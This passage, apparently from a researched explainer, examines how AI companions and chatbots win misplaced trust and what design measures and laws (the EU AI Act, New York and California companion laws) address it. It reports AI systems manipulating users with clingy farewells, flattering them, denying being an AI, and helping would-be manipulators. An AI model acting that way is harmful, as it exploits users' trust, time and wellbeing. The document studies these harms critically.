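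One way to separate these cases from the farewell messages is to ask whether the person would approve afterwards. Someone calmed and led out of a collapsed building by a robot would probably forgive it for sounding more confident than the facts justified. A user seems less likely to be grateful for 80 more seconds with Jessie. The dementia case is the hardest because the patient may never be able to give an opinion.

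Sætra's objection is about harm to people who may never have met the robot. He thinks even white lies do harm. If you always praise your partner's clothes, your partner can no longer rely on your opinion of them. Robots could do similar harm on a much larger scale, and he describes two ways this might happen.

People who discover that a robot has deceived them learn to trust less, and Sætra expects the distrust to spread from robots to other people. Over a longer period, evolution might also come to favour people who respond less to social signals, because deceptive robots exploit those who respond readily. This could happen even if nobody noticed the deception.

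Sætra argues for these effects but does not measure them, and he calls for research on both. The first is plausible but uncertain, because someone fooled by an app might simply stop trusting apps. The adults who followed the robot iCub's judgement about weights but not about social questions drew a finer distinction than that. The second would take many generations, and companion apps will presumably be very different by then.

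The closest evidence is the three-week study in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives. But the study measured satisfaction, not trust, and the participants had no particular reason to feel deceived. If chatbots damage human relationships, it may be because they are easier company than other people, which wouldn't require deception.

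Sætra also rejects the idea that a robot can take the blame. He compares robots to costumes that their designers wear at a masquerade. However complicated a robot is, somebody chose to make it and release it, and he holds that person responsible even for behaviour they couldn't predict.

### Do the benefits or the user's consent excuse it?

Many users would say the critics ignore what companion apps do for them. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas cited in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). He and his colleagues have also found that AI companions reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

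A week is too short to show what happens over years, but there is no good reason to dismiss these benefits. They are a strong argument against banning simulated affection but a poor defence of the farewell messages, because an app can make people feel heard and still let them leave.

The exception is a user who has asked the app to play a jealous lover. The clinging is then part of the story, and a cheerful goodbye would break character. It then matters whether she chose this and can easily turn it off.

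A second defence is that adults know they are talking to software and have agreed to the terms. Consent can make a large moral difference. In a phrase that Berzuk and colleagues quote, it "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". But they argue that informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse, and that social robots interfere with both.

A robot's body doesn't show everything it can do. It may have cameras in places where no animal has eyes, or look up a customer's social media while it chats. People may also keep responding socially to a robot after someone has explained how it works. In one experiment, researchers told participants they could stop a tedious task whenever they liked. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half did. Another robot got people to reveal intimate information by first sharing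 "secrets" of its own.

Berzuk and colleagues also consider a small humanoid robot called NAO, which researchers tested with an autistic child. The child made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher, but the researchers warned that autistic children might become permanently attached to it. A parent who wants the robot's help usually has to accept the company's contract as it stands. The child may tell the robot secrets without understanding that it can pass them on to adults.

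They compare the makers of social robots with bars. The law in Canada, where they work, makes bars partly responsible for looking after drinkers, because bars profit from selling something that weakens drinkers' judgement. A company that profits from robots designed to lower people's guard might owe its customers a similar duty.

Describing social robots as inherently deceptive goes too far. People also form attachments to film characters they know don't exist, and nobody concludes that they can't consent to watching a film. The experiment with the tedious task is also less alarming than it sounds, since people are well known to obey human experimenters too.

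Still, the farewell experiments support the more modest claim that knowing you are talking to an AI isn't enough to protect you from manipulation. The participants knew Jessie was an AI, and many still answered politely when it tried to keep them from leaving. Recognising a particular message as manipulation seems to have helped more, at least against curiosity. So a notice that "this is an AI" may protect people less than being able to recognise the trick. Berzuk and colleagues similarly recommend that designers make a robot's deceptive features as obvious as possible and confine them to matters that wouldn't affect someone's decision to use it.

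Better information would not have solved the problem at Character.AI. Even users who agree to let a company keep their chats, and who read its promise not to sell them, can't give informed consent to a future owner nobody has named. Millions of the users whose chats were at stake were children.

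## Design measures that tie trust to reliability

People can't give informed consent to risks they can't foresee, so designers have looked for other ways to keep trust in line with how reliable a machine is. They can make the machine seem less human when users first encounter it, mark answers that are probably wrong, get users to think before accepting advice, or train a model not to manipulate people. Researchers have tested some of these measures in large experiments, but others are still proposals.

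### Showing uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, using words, a percentage or a label such as "low confidence". People see it when they are deciding whether to believe the answer. If it works, they accept the good answers and check the doubtful ones.

The wording makes a big difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

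| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on the neutral "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". They seem to assume an answer is fairly confident unless they see a sign of doubt, so it matters a lot whether chatbots hedge when they should.

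In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the AI models' wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the hedges were little help to a reader, because 64% of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40% of unhedged ones. When a question left out something essential, the models usually guessed what it meant and answered. Only 27 of 471 such answers first mentioned the gap or the assumption.

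Training may be partly why language models sound overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a suggestion that people prefer answers that sound certain, so training on their preferences rewards certainty, much as it rewards agreement.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much well-placed hedges help people spot an AI's mistakes. They showed 210 people recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks one. Most participants couldn't see which piece the AI had picked and had to judge from its message. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. Other participants, who saw messages that described the piece precisely and included a hedge when the choice was wrong, accepted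 only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The researchers could place those hedges so well because they already knew which choices were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, the hedges could do more harm than good. Given one right and one wrong choice at random, that uncertainty would identify the wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

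Models do better on factual questions, where *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the equivalent figure at 70% to 85%. That is still too low for a chatbot to rely on withholding its doubtful answers. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Out of every 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to fewer than 38 right and about two wrong. The doctor in the worked example had the same problem, since an average didn't tell her which patients the program would fail.

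Even imperfect signals of reliability can help people judge somewhat better how much to trust a model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that when the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, people's confidence in its answers was closer to its real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People also have to understand the display. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so a display meant to encourage checking would have given her a reason to skip it.

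Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers assigned each answer high or low confidence regardless of whether it was right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, a very small difference given that the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated only a screenshot, though, and someone about to take the drug might read the label more carefully.

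The type of display stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. People only need the display before they know that, so this isn't a failure. But participants lost more trust in a chatbot that had been confident and wrong than they gained in one that had been hesitant and right, which gives honest developers a reason to be cautious about having a chatbot express confidence.

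A general warning can also help if it is framed well. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people either a medical AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error protected people better, although both figures contain the same information.

### Explanations

An explanation acts at the same moment as an uncertainty display. In principle, it lets people check the reasoning behind an answer instead of judging the answer by its tone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

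| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, but when it was right they helped less than explanations did.

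The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. If all mistakes are equally harmful, users answer more questions correctly with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. A company with a fairly accurate chatbot can therefore raise its users' average accuracy by adding explanations, but this makes the chatbot's errors harder to catch, which would not be worth it if those errors were the dangerous ones.

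Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may have clicked more often. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly relevant pages, but a chatbot that invented its references could gain the same credibility.

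Contradictions in the explanations helped people reject wrong answers. People accepted 83.3% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but only 69.7% when it contradicted itself. If newer models contradict themselves less often but are still sometimes wrong, users will lose one of the few warnings they notice.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried giving people arguments on both sides. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to hard science and maths problems that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong.

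| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw none of it, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that showing the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

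The two-sided explanations look promising, but each group had only 25 people. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers, which could easily be chance. Users may also prefer one-sided explanations, which people found helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for two-sided ones.

Explanations may work better when they are easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. If a chatbot quotes the relevant sentence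 of a tenancy law, its user can look it up in a minute, whereas checking a page of fluent legal reasoning could take her all afternoon.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Uncertainty displays and explanations don't help people who ignore them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. They tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts this habit, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with it.

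In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its designs by user ratings would probably drop the most effective ones. Similarly, OpenAI released a flattering model because the people who tried it liked it.

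Forcing also seems to help some people more than others. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that those who benefited most in the Harvard work tended to enjoy effortful thinking. In research cited by *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who least enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

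The drone experiments are another reason for doubt, because participants gave their own answer before they heard the robot's and still usually reversed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first wasn't enough to protect them, though they might have deferred even more if the robot had spoken first.

People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved problems before seeing an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most sure. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right. Confidence therefore leads people to reject some good advice as well as some bad advice.

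The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than it suits most chatbot users. People who ask a chatbot how a tax rule works usually ask because they have no answer of their own to commit to.

### Saying that it is a machine

Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine corrects the first impression that it is a person. Some laws require this disclosure, but that does not show that it changes what people do.

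Disclosing that a system is an AI should matter most when people would otherwise mistake it for a human. In the week-long texting experiment, participants trusted an AI that posed as a human and denied being artificial. Nobody ran the same experiment with an AI that disclosed what it was, so we don't know how much of that trust would have remained.

Disclosing that a chatbot is software is less useful when people already know it. The participants who answered Jessie politely knew it was an AI. The meta-analysis comparing human and artificial partners also suggests that disclosure might make people like a chatbot less without making them much more careful.

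Its effect on attachment is also uncertain. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency. But Replika's maker markets it as an AI companion, and many users still fall in love with it. A single notice at sign-up may do little to prevent attachment, while a reminder during an intimate conversation might do more. If so, the reminder could hurt users who benefit from the relationship but help those who are trying to leave it.

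A notice that the user is talking to an AI also leaves out facts that may matter more to her, such as who earns money when she keeps talking and what would happen to her chats if the company failed.

### Limiting human likeness to what the task needs

Designers can also remove some of the cues that make people see a machine as a person. Babel and colleagues propose four levels based on what a system claims about itself rather than what users imagine.

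| Level | What the system claims | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Robot vacuums, delivery robots |
| 1 | Some human features, with reminders that it is a machine | Information assistants, routine service robots |
| 2 | Goals of its own, such as "I believe in you!" | Exercise coaches, children's learning tools |
| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

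They think Level 1 should be standard for most products. Any higher level needs a good reason, and every level needs consent. They suggest getting consent through a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks instead of a line in a user agreement.

A single sentence can move a machine up several levels. A plain robot vacuum is at Level 0, but one that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3 because it speaks, calls itself "I" and claims a feeling. If it added that it is a robot and can't really love things, it would drop to Level 1. Babel and colleagues put Replika at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them.

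A robot's claims about its feelings can influence people. In one experiment, a small humanoid robot tried to change people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had more success when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it said that its vision system had counted the beans, even though the emotional appeal contained no information about the jar.

The framework is an untested draft, and its levels don't always match how well a message manipulates people. "I exist solely for you" is clearly Level 3, but Jessie's users stayed less than half as long after that message as they did after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which contains no claim to have feelings. A company could therefore remove every declaration of love from its app and still keep the most effective farewell.

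Making machines less humanlike wouldn't do much to stop people from trusting their competence too much either. In the drone experiment, a box with cameras changed people's answers almost as often as an expressive humanoid did. Reducing human likeness seems better suited to stopping people from wrongly expecting goodwill.

The emergency cases are the weakest part of the proposal. Babel and colleagues imagine a robot saying "I will miss you if you die" to someone who is suicidal. They want the person to have consented beforehand, which will often be impossible. The statement would also be a strange choice if the robot could truthfully mention a friend or relative who would miss the person.

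### Cues that are costly to fake

The measures so far change what a machine shows people. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) say that a good trust cue meets three conditions: the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects something real about the system, and it leads the intended users to the right level of trust.

Their example is an imaginary app called HealthChecker, which sends suggested diagnoses to patients and their doctors. An explanation of a diagnosis might help a doctor spot a mistake, but a patient who can't judge the explanation might assume the app is good just because it offers one. The same cue can therefore meet the third condition for one user but not for another.

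To discourage makers from using misleading cues, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification by an established review board, thorough documentation and a record of successful audits. This applies costly signaling theory to AI. They admit that the expense could push smaller firms out of the market.

A high fee alone doesn't make an audit certificate evidence of a good system. Suppose an audit costs $300,000. A careless company that expects to earn $50 million will pay, while an honest start-up that expects to earn $200,000 can't. If every company that pays gets a certificate, the certificate shows only that a company could afford the audit. It identifies good systems only if bad ones fail. A government or charity could therefore pay the fee for small firms without making the certificate less informative, as long as the tests stayed strict.

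There is some evidence that documenting a system's performance helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 paper by Sendak and colleagues on "model facts" labels, which helped clinicians match their trust to a system's reliability. But documents go out of date. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model's behaviour changed within days, and a certificate for the old version would not have described the new one. Fraudsters can also copy a certificate's logo as easily as a bank's, so users need a way to check the certificate with its issuer.

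### Testing and training models not to manipulate

Developers can also try to remove the manipulation itself, which would protect even people who never check anything. They need tests to know whether they have succeeded.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether an AI agent would help its user manipulate someone else. Half of its 110 requests were written as if from would-be manipulators, who wanted help with things like keeping someone "emotionally hooked" or making an urgent request for money seem reasonable. The other half were written as if from people who feared they were being manipulated. A model could avoid helping the manipulators by refusing every request about relationships, but then it would not help the people who feared manipulation either.

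The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a small model that people can run on their own computers. According to an AI judge, it gave harmful help to 38 of the 55 manipulators. Adding a general safety instruction lowered the count only to 33. The researchers then added a filter designed for manipulative relationships, and the count fell to zero.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide which replies to block and so removed those the judge would have counted as harmful. A second AI judge also found no harmful help after filtering, which is better evidence. But before filtering, it had rated only 36.4% of the replies to manipulators as harmful, compared with 69.1% for the first judge. Human reviewers also found harmful help hard to judge. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether the agent had given it only 81% of the time, compared with 98% for whether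 the agent had refused.

In the main test, the filter also received information on which requests came from manipulators. Without that information, it still stopped all the harmful replies, but it also blocked one to a person asking whether a chat partner was manipulating them. One such mistake is minor in a test of 110 requests, but a service with millions of users could block many such replies, and victims may already be embarrassed to ask for help.

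Tests for whether a chatbot manipulates its own users also need to measure the effect on people, as Google DeepMind's evaluation did. An app that relied on curiosity, the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments, could score well on a test that checked only for guilt trips and threats.

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit their psychological weaknesses. It allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection. It also says that Claude should help people who come to it for emotional support find other support in their lives. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out flattery and psychological manipulation in pursuit of the model's own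 agenda. It says models should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

These policies cover many of the harms that researchers have measured, but a model may not follow them. In Naveed and Fain's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user much less often when instructed to put accuracy first. This suggests that the default version had room to improve. It doesn't prove that the default version breached the policy, because the user is sometimes right and the Model Spec sets no acceptable rate for siding with the user.

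The constitution also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The system in the week-long texting experiment, built partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made such denials. The experiment shows that people can build a deceptive product from a general-purpose model, which is a good reason to test finished products as well as the models inside them. It doesn't show that the policy has failed, because Anthropic published the constitution after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

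### Honest mistakes and deliberate exploitation

Most of these measures assume that the maker wants people's trust to be accurate. Uncertainty displays, easily checked explanations and forcing can help users catch a product's mistakes, but a dishonest company can leave them out or use them to make its product more convincing, for example by attaching "95% confident" to a sales pitch. Babel and colleagues cite research in which deceptive explanations written by AI were more persuasive than honest ones.

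To protect themselves from a dishonest maker, people need measures that the maker doesn't control. Independent testing and certification can help if the tester is willing to fail a paying customer. Before opening an app, users can also apply the idea of deciding first by choosing how long to stay or how much to spend. *AI Watchdog* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet tested cognitive forcing against manipulation in long conversations with AI. The drone experiments suggest that people might not stick to a private decision under much pressure.

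Even an honest maker may supply a tool that someone uses to exploit other people. The maker's training and filters could help prevent this, especially while scammers depend on services such as ChatGPT. These measures do much less against someone who runs an open model on their own computer, where they can remove the filter.

The victim of such a scam never sees the chatbot's settings, and any disclosure or certificate she sees may be fake. A delay outside the conversation could still protect her. If her bank held a large transfer for a day and asked her to describe the investment to a member of staff, she would have to think about it before the money left, whether a person or a chatbot had persuaded her to send it.

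## What laws and professional standards require

A company that profits from misplaced trust has little reason to make its chatbot express uncertainty or show less affection unless it is forced to. Professional bodies have written voluntary standards, and governments have begun to pass binding laws. Most of these rules apply while trust is forming, when someone might mistake a machine for a person or believe that it has feelings. Fewer limit what a company may do with that trust afterward.

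### Standards for robots and simulated empathy

In 2010, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds research, helped bring together experts from technology, industry, law, social science and the arts. They wrote five principles, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The principles are for the people who design, sell and use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which were for the robots themselves.

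Under the fourth EPSRC principle of robotics, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that this concern came from the experts, while the funders mainly wanted to calm public fear of robots. She says the academics agreed to a striking degree that the greatest moral hazards were robots' charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them.

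The principle doesn't rule out comforting illusions. Boden and colleagues welcome robot toys as company for people who can't look after a pet. But they worry that once an owner is attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge the family for meeting them. For example, a robot dog might whimper until somebody paid for its "food".

Their remedy is to let anyone "lift the curtain" and find out what a robot really is, and perhaps what its maker built it to do. They suggest a bar code on the robot or a public register of its functions. The fifth principle adds that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for the robot, perhaps through a register like Britain's for cars. An owner would learn much more from these measures than from a notice that she is talking to a machine.

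The group found the fourth principle the hardest to phrase, and its two published versions don't quite match. In the semi-legal version, transparency is the alternative to deception. Under the version for the general public, nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. Suppose a companion app openly describes itself as software and then begs a lonely man to buy it a present. Its maker could argue that the app met the semi-legal version, but would find it harder to argue that it met the public one. Neither version defines "vulnerable". Sharkey and Sharkey call the principle a step in the right direction that needs more detail.

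The principles aren't law and weren't meant to be. They became part of BS 8611, a 2016 British Standard that guides the ethical design of robots.

The engineering organisation IEEE has written more detailed guidance. Its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), known as IEEE 7014, covers machines that imitate aspects of human empathy. In February 2026, its standards board approved an extension for companions and assistants, the *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026).

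*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) explains emulated empathy, the idea behind the extension, whose working group McStay chaired. Weak empathy means detecting someone's emotional state and responding to it. Strong empathy adds feeling and a sense of responsibility for the other person. A system with emulated empathy has only the weak kind but appears to have the strong kind, so users may expect more loyalty than they will get.

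The extension makes 29 recommendations. Companies should explain weak empathy when someone signs up, repeat the explanation during long sessions, look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help. They should also design for wellbeing instead of time spent on the app, according to the summary in the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. (McStay runs the lab, so neither source is independent.) Choosing a farewell because it keeps people chatting would go against that advice. McStay accepts that the standard will have little effect until regulators refer to it in their rules.

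### The duty to say that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, AI companions or social robots in the EU to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

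The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the law, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. One prominent notice telling users they are dealing with an AI will usually do. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". Where users may become attached or dependent, as with AI companions, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary.

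A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The system in the week-long texting experiment denied being artificial, which would be illegal for a product, but the Act exempts systems built solely for research.

Companies don't have to disclose what is already obvious, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A computer-controlled character in a single-player video game can qualify, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't.

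The Commission says the notice should help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. The notice can only partly do this, because someone who learns that her medical adviser is a chatbot still doesn't know how often it is wrong.

The duty also does not cover a common kind of fraud. It applies to AI systems that interact with people directly, and the Commission excludes cases where a human uses AI to help write messages. Workers in the scam compounds copied ChatGPT's drafts into their conversations by hand, so their victims were not interacting with an AI directly. Fraud is illegal regardless, but if people come to expect every AI to identify itself, they may more readily believe that a stranger who does not is human and sincere.

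A late amendment to the Act did not postpone this duty. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended deadlines for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. It also gave existing AI systems that generate content until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, a deadline that has now passed. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the amendment also banned AI designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change affects how a companion app may treat a willing adult user.

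### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically for AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is not human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | When a reasonable person might otherwise think it is human |
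| Extra rules for minors | None in this law | Reminder every three hours to take a break, and steps to prevent sexually explicit material |
| Users who mention suicide | Company must have a procedure for responding | Company must have a procedure, publish it and, from July 2027, report on it each year |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

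California's rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties, at least under this law.

Neither law regulates how a chatbot may respond to a goodbye. An earlier version of SB 243 came closer by requiring companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

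China's internet regulator addressed the problem in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft required emotional companions to let users leave easily and without obstruction, and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. The Emotional AI Lab now counts China among the countries with rules on humanlike AI. A ban on obstructing users who leave suits the farewell problem much better than a disclosure rule, because an inspector can test compliance by saying goodbye 200 times and reading the answers, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Some cases would still be arguable, since "before you go, I want to say one more thing" delays people without refusing to let them leave.

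Laws on AI companions also have to define what counts as a companion. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes tools such as customer service bots. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. In 2025, McStay and a colleague surveyed British teenagers aged 13 to 18 and found that about 79% had used an AI companion. ChatGPT was the most common answer, named by 78% of users. About 5% gave romance or sex as a reason, far fewer than wanted advice.

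The British government announced in June 2026 that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay points out that a ban on sexual role-play is fairly easy to write but would not cover an assistant that a teenager treats as a confidant. The government also wants to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots, a term nobody has yet defined. A broad definition might cover any assistant with a warm manner, including one that helps a teenager ask her parents for help.

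### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act covers what a system does after it has won someone's trust. It binds companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

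The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
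4. The result causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also plausibly cause the harm by changing people's behaviour. The Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of AI toys that encourage children to take risks. It lists AI companions that make users more engaged as unlikely to cause significant harm, so long as they don't manipulate people.

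### A companion that pleads with its user

Suppose a woman says goodnight to her companion app at midnight. It tells her that it exists only for her and will be alone without her, so she keeps chatting until two. This happens most nights for three months. She is exhausted, makes serious mistakes at work and loses her job. Could a regulator use Article 5 against the company?

The first condition is easy to meet if the company offers the app in the EU, but the second is harder. She could read every word, so the technique wasn't subliminal. But the Commission says that a technique that people notice can still be manipulative if they can't control or resist its effect. This is broader than Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence. No human has to intend the manipulation either. The Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate because their training data contain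 examples of it, or because people give it good ratings.

The company could reply that the pleas were an accident of training. The Commission accepts that "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took appropriate precautions. The regulator would need the company's records to assess this defence. The behaviour would be hard to call incidental if staff had compared several farewells and kept the one that held people longest. If the company had never checked how the farewells affected people, the dispute would be about whether it should have.

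For the third condition, the regulator could cite the farewell experiments, in which needy replies kept people in the conversation. The Commission suggests borrowing from EU consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Experiments on other people are therefore relevant evidence. But the effect was small. The needy replies added less than half a minute on average, and many people kept trying to leave. A company would call that a minor influence, which the Commission says is not enough.

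The fourth condition is probably the hardest to prove. The most effective reply gained an average of 80 seconds. Even if that happened every night, it would add up to only about eight hours a year, which few people would call significant harm. The woman lost two hours a night, which that average can't explain. The regulator would have to show that the pleas kept her there, but she might have stayed because she liked the conversation, couldn't sleep or was dreading work.

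Her chat history could help. If she typed "goodnight" at midnight and five more times before two, she evidently wanted to leave. Nights when the app gave an ordinary farewell would be even better evidence. If she usually logged off promptly on those nights, the pleas probably caused much of the delay. The company holds these records, and she may have deleted her copy. Linking the lost sleep to the lost job would then take evidence from outside the app.

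The case would be simpler if the companion had begged for presents and she had spent her savings on them. Her bank statements would show how much she lost and when, and the messages before each payment would suggest why. Boden and colleagues had a similar danger in mind in 2010.

The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, so the regulator can act before someone loses a job. But it would have to predict significant harm from experiments that lasted minutes, because nobody has yet randomly assigned people to clingy or ordinary companions for several months.

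The ban on exploiting vulnerability might not do much to help a lonely woman who depends on a companion app. The ban covers vulnerability due to age, so it would fit better if she were 13 or 85, but it doesn't list loneliness. She may also have been content when she installed the app and become dependent by using it. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities" and treats them as one of the gaps in existing law. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also examines the difficulty of addressing the harms of companions under existing law.

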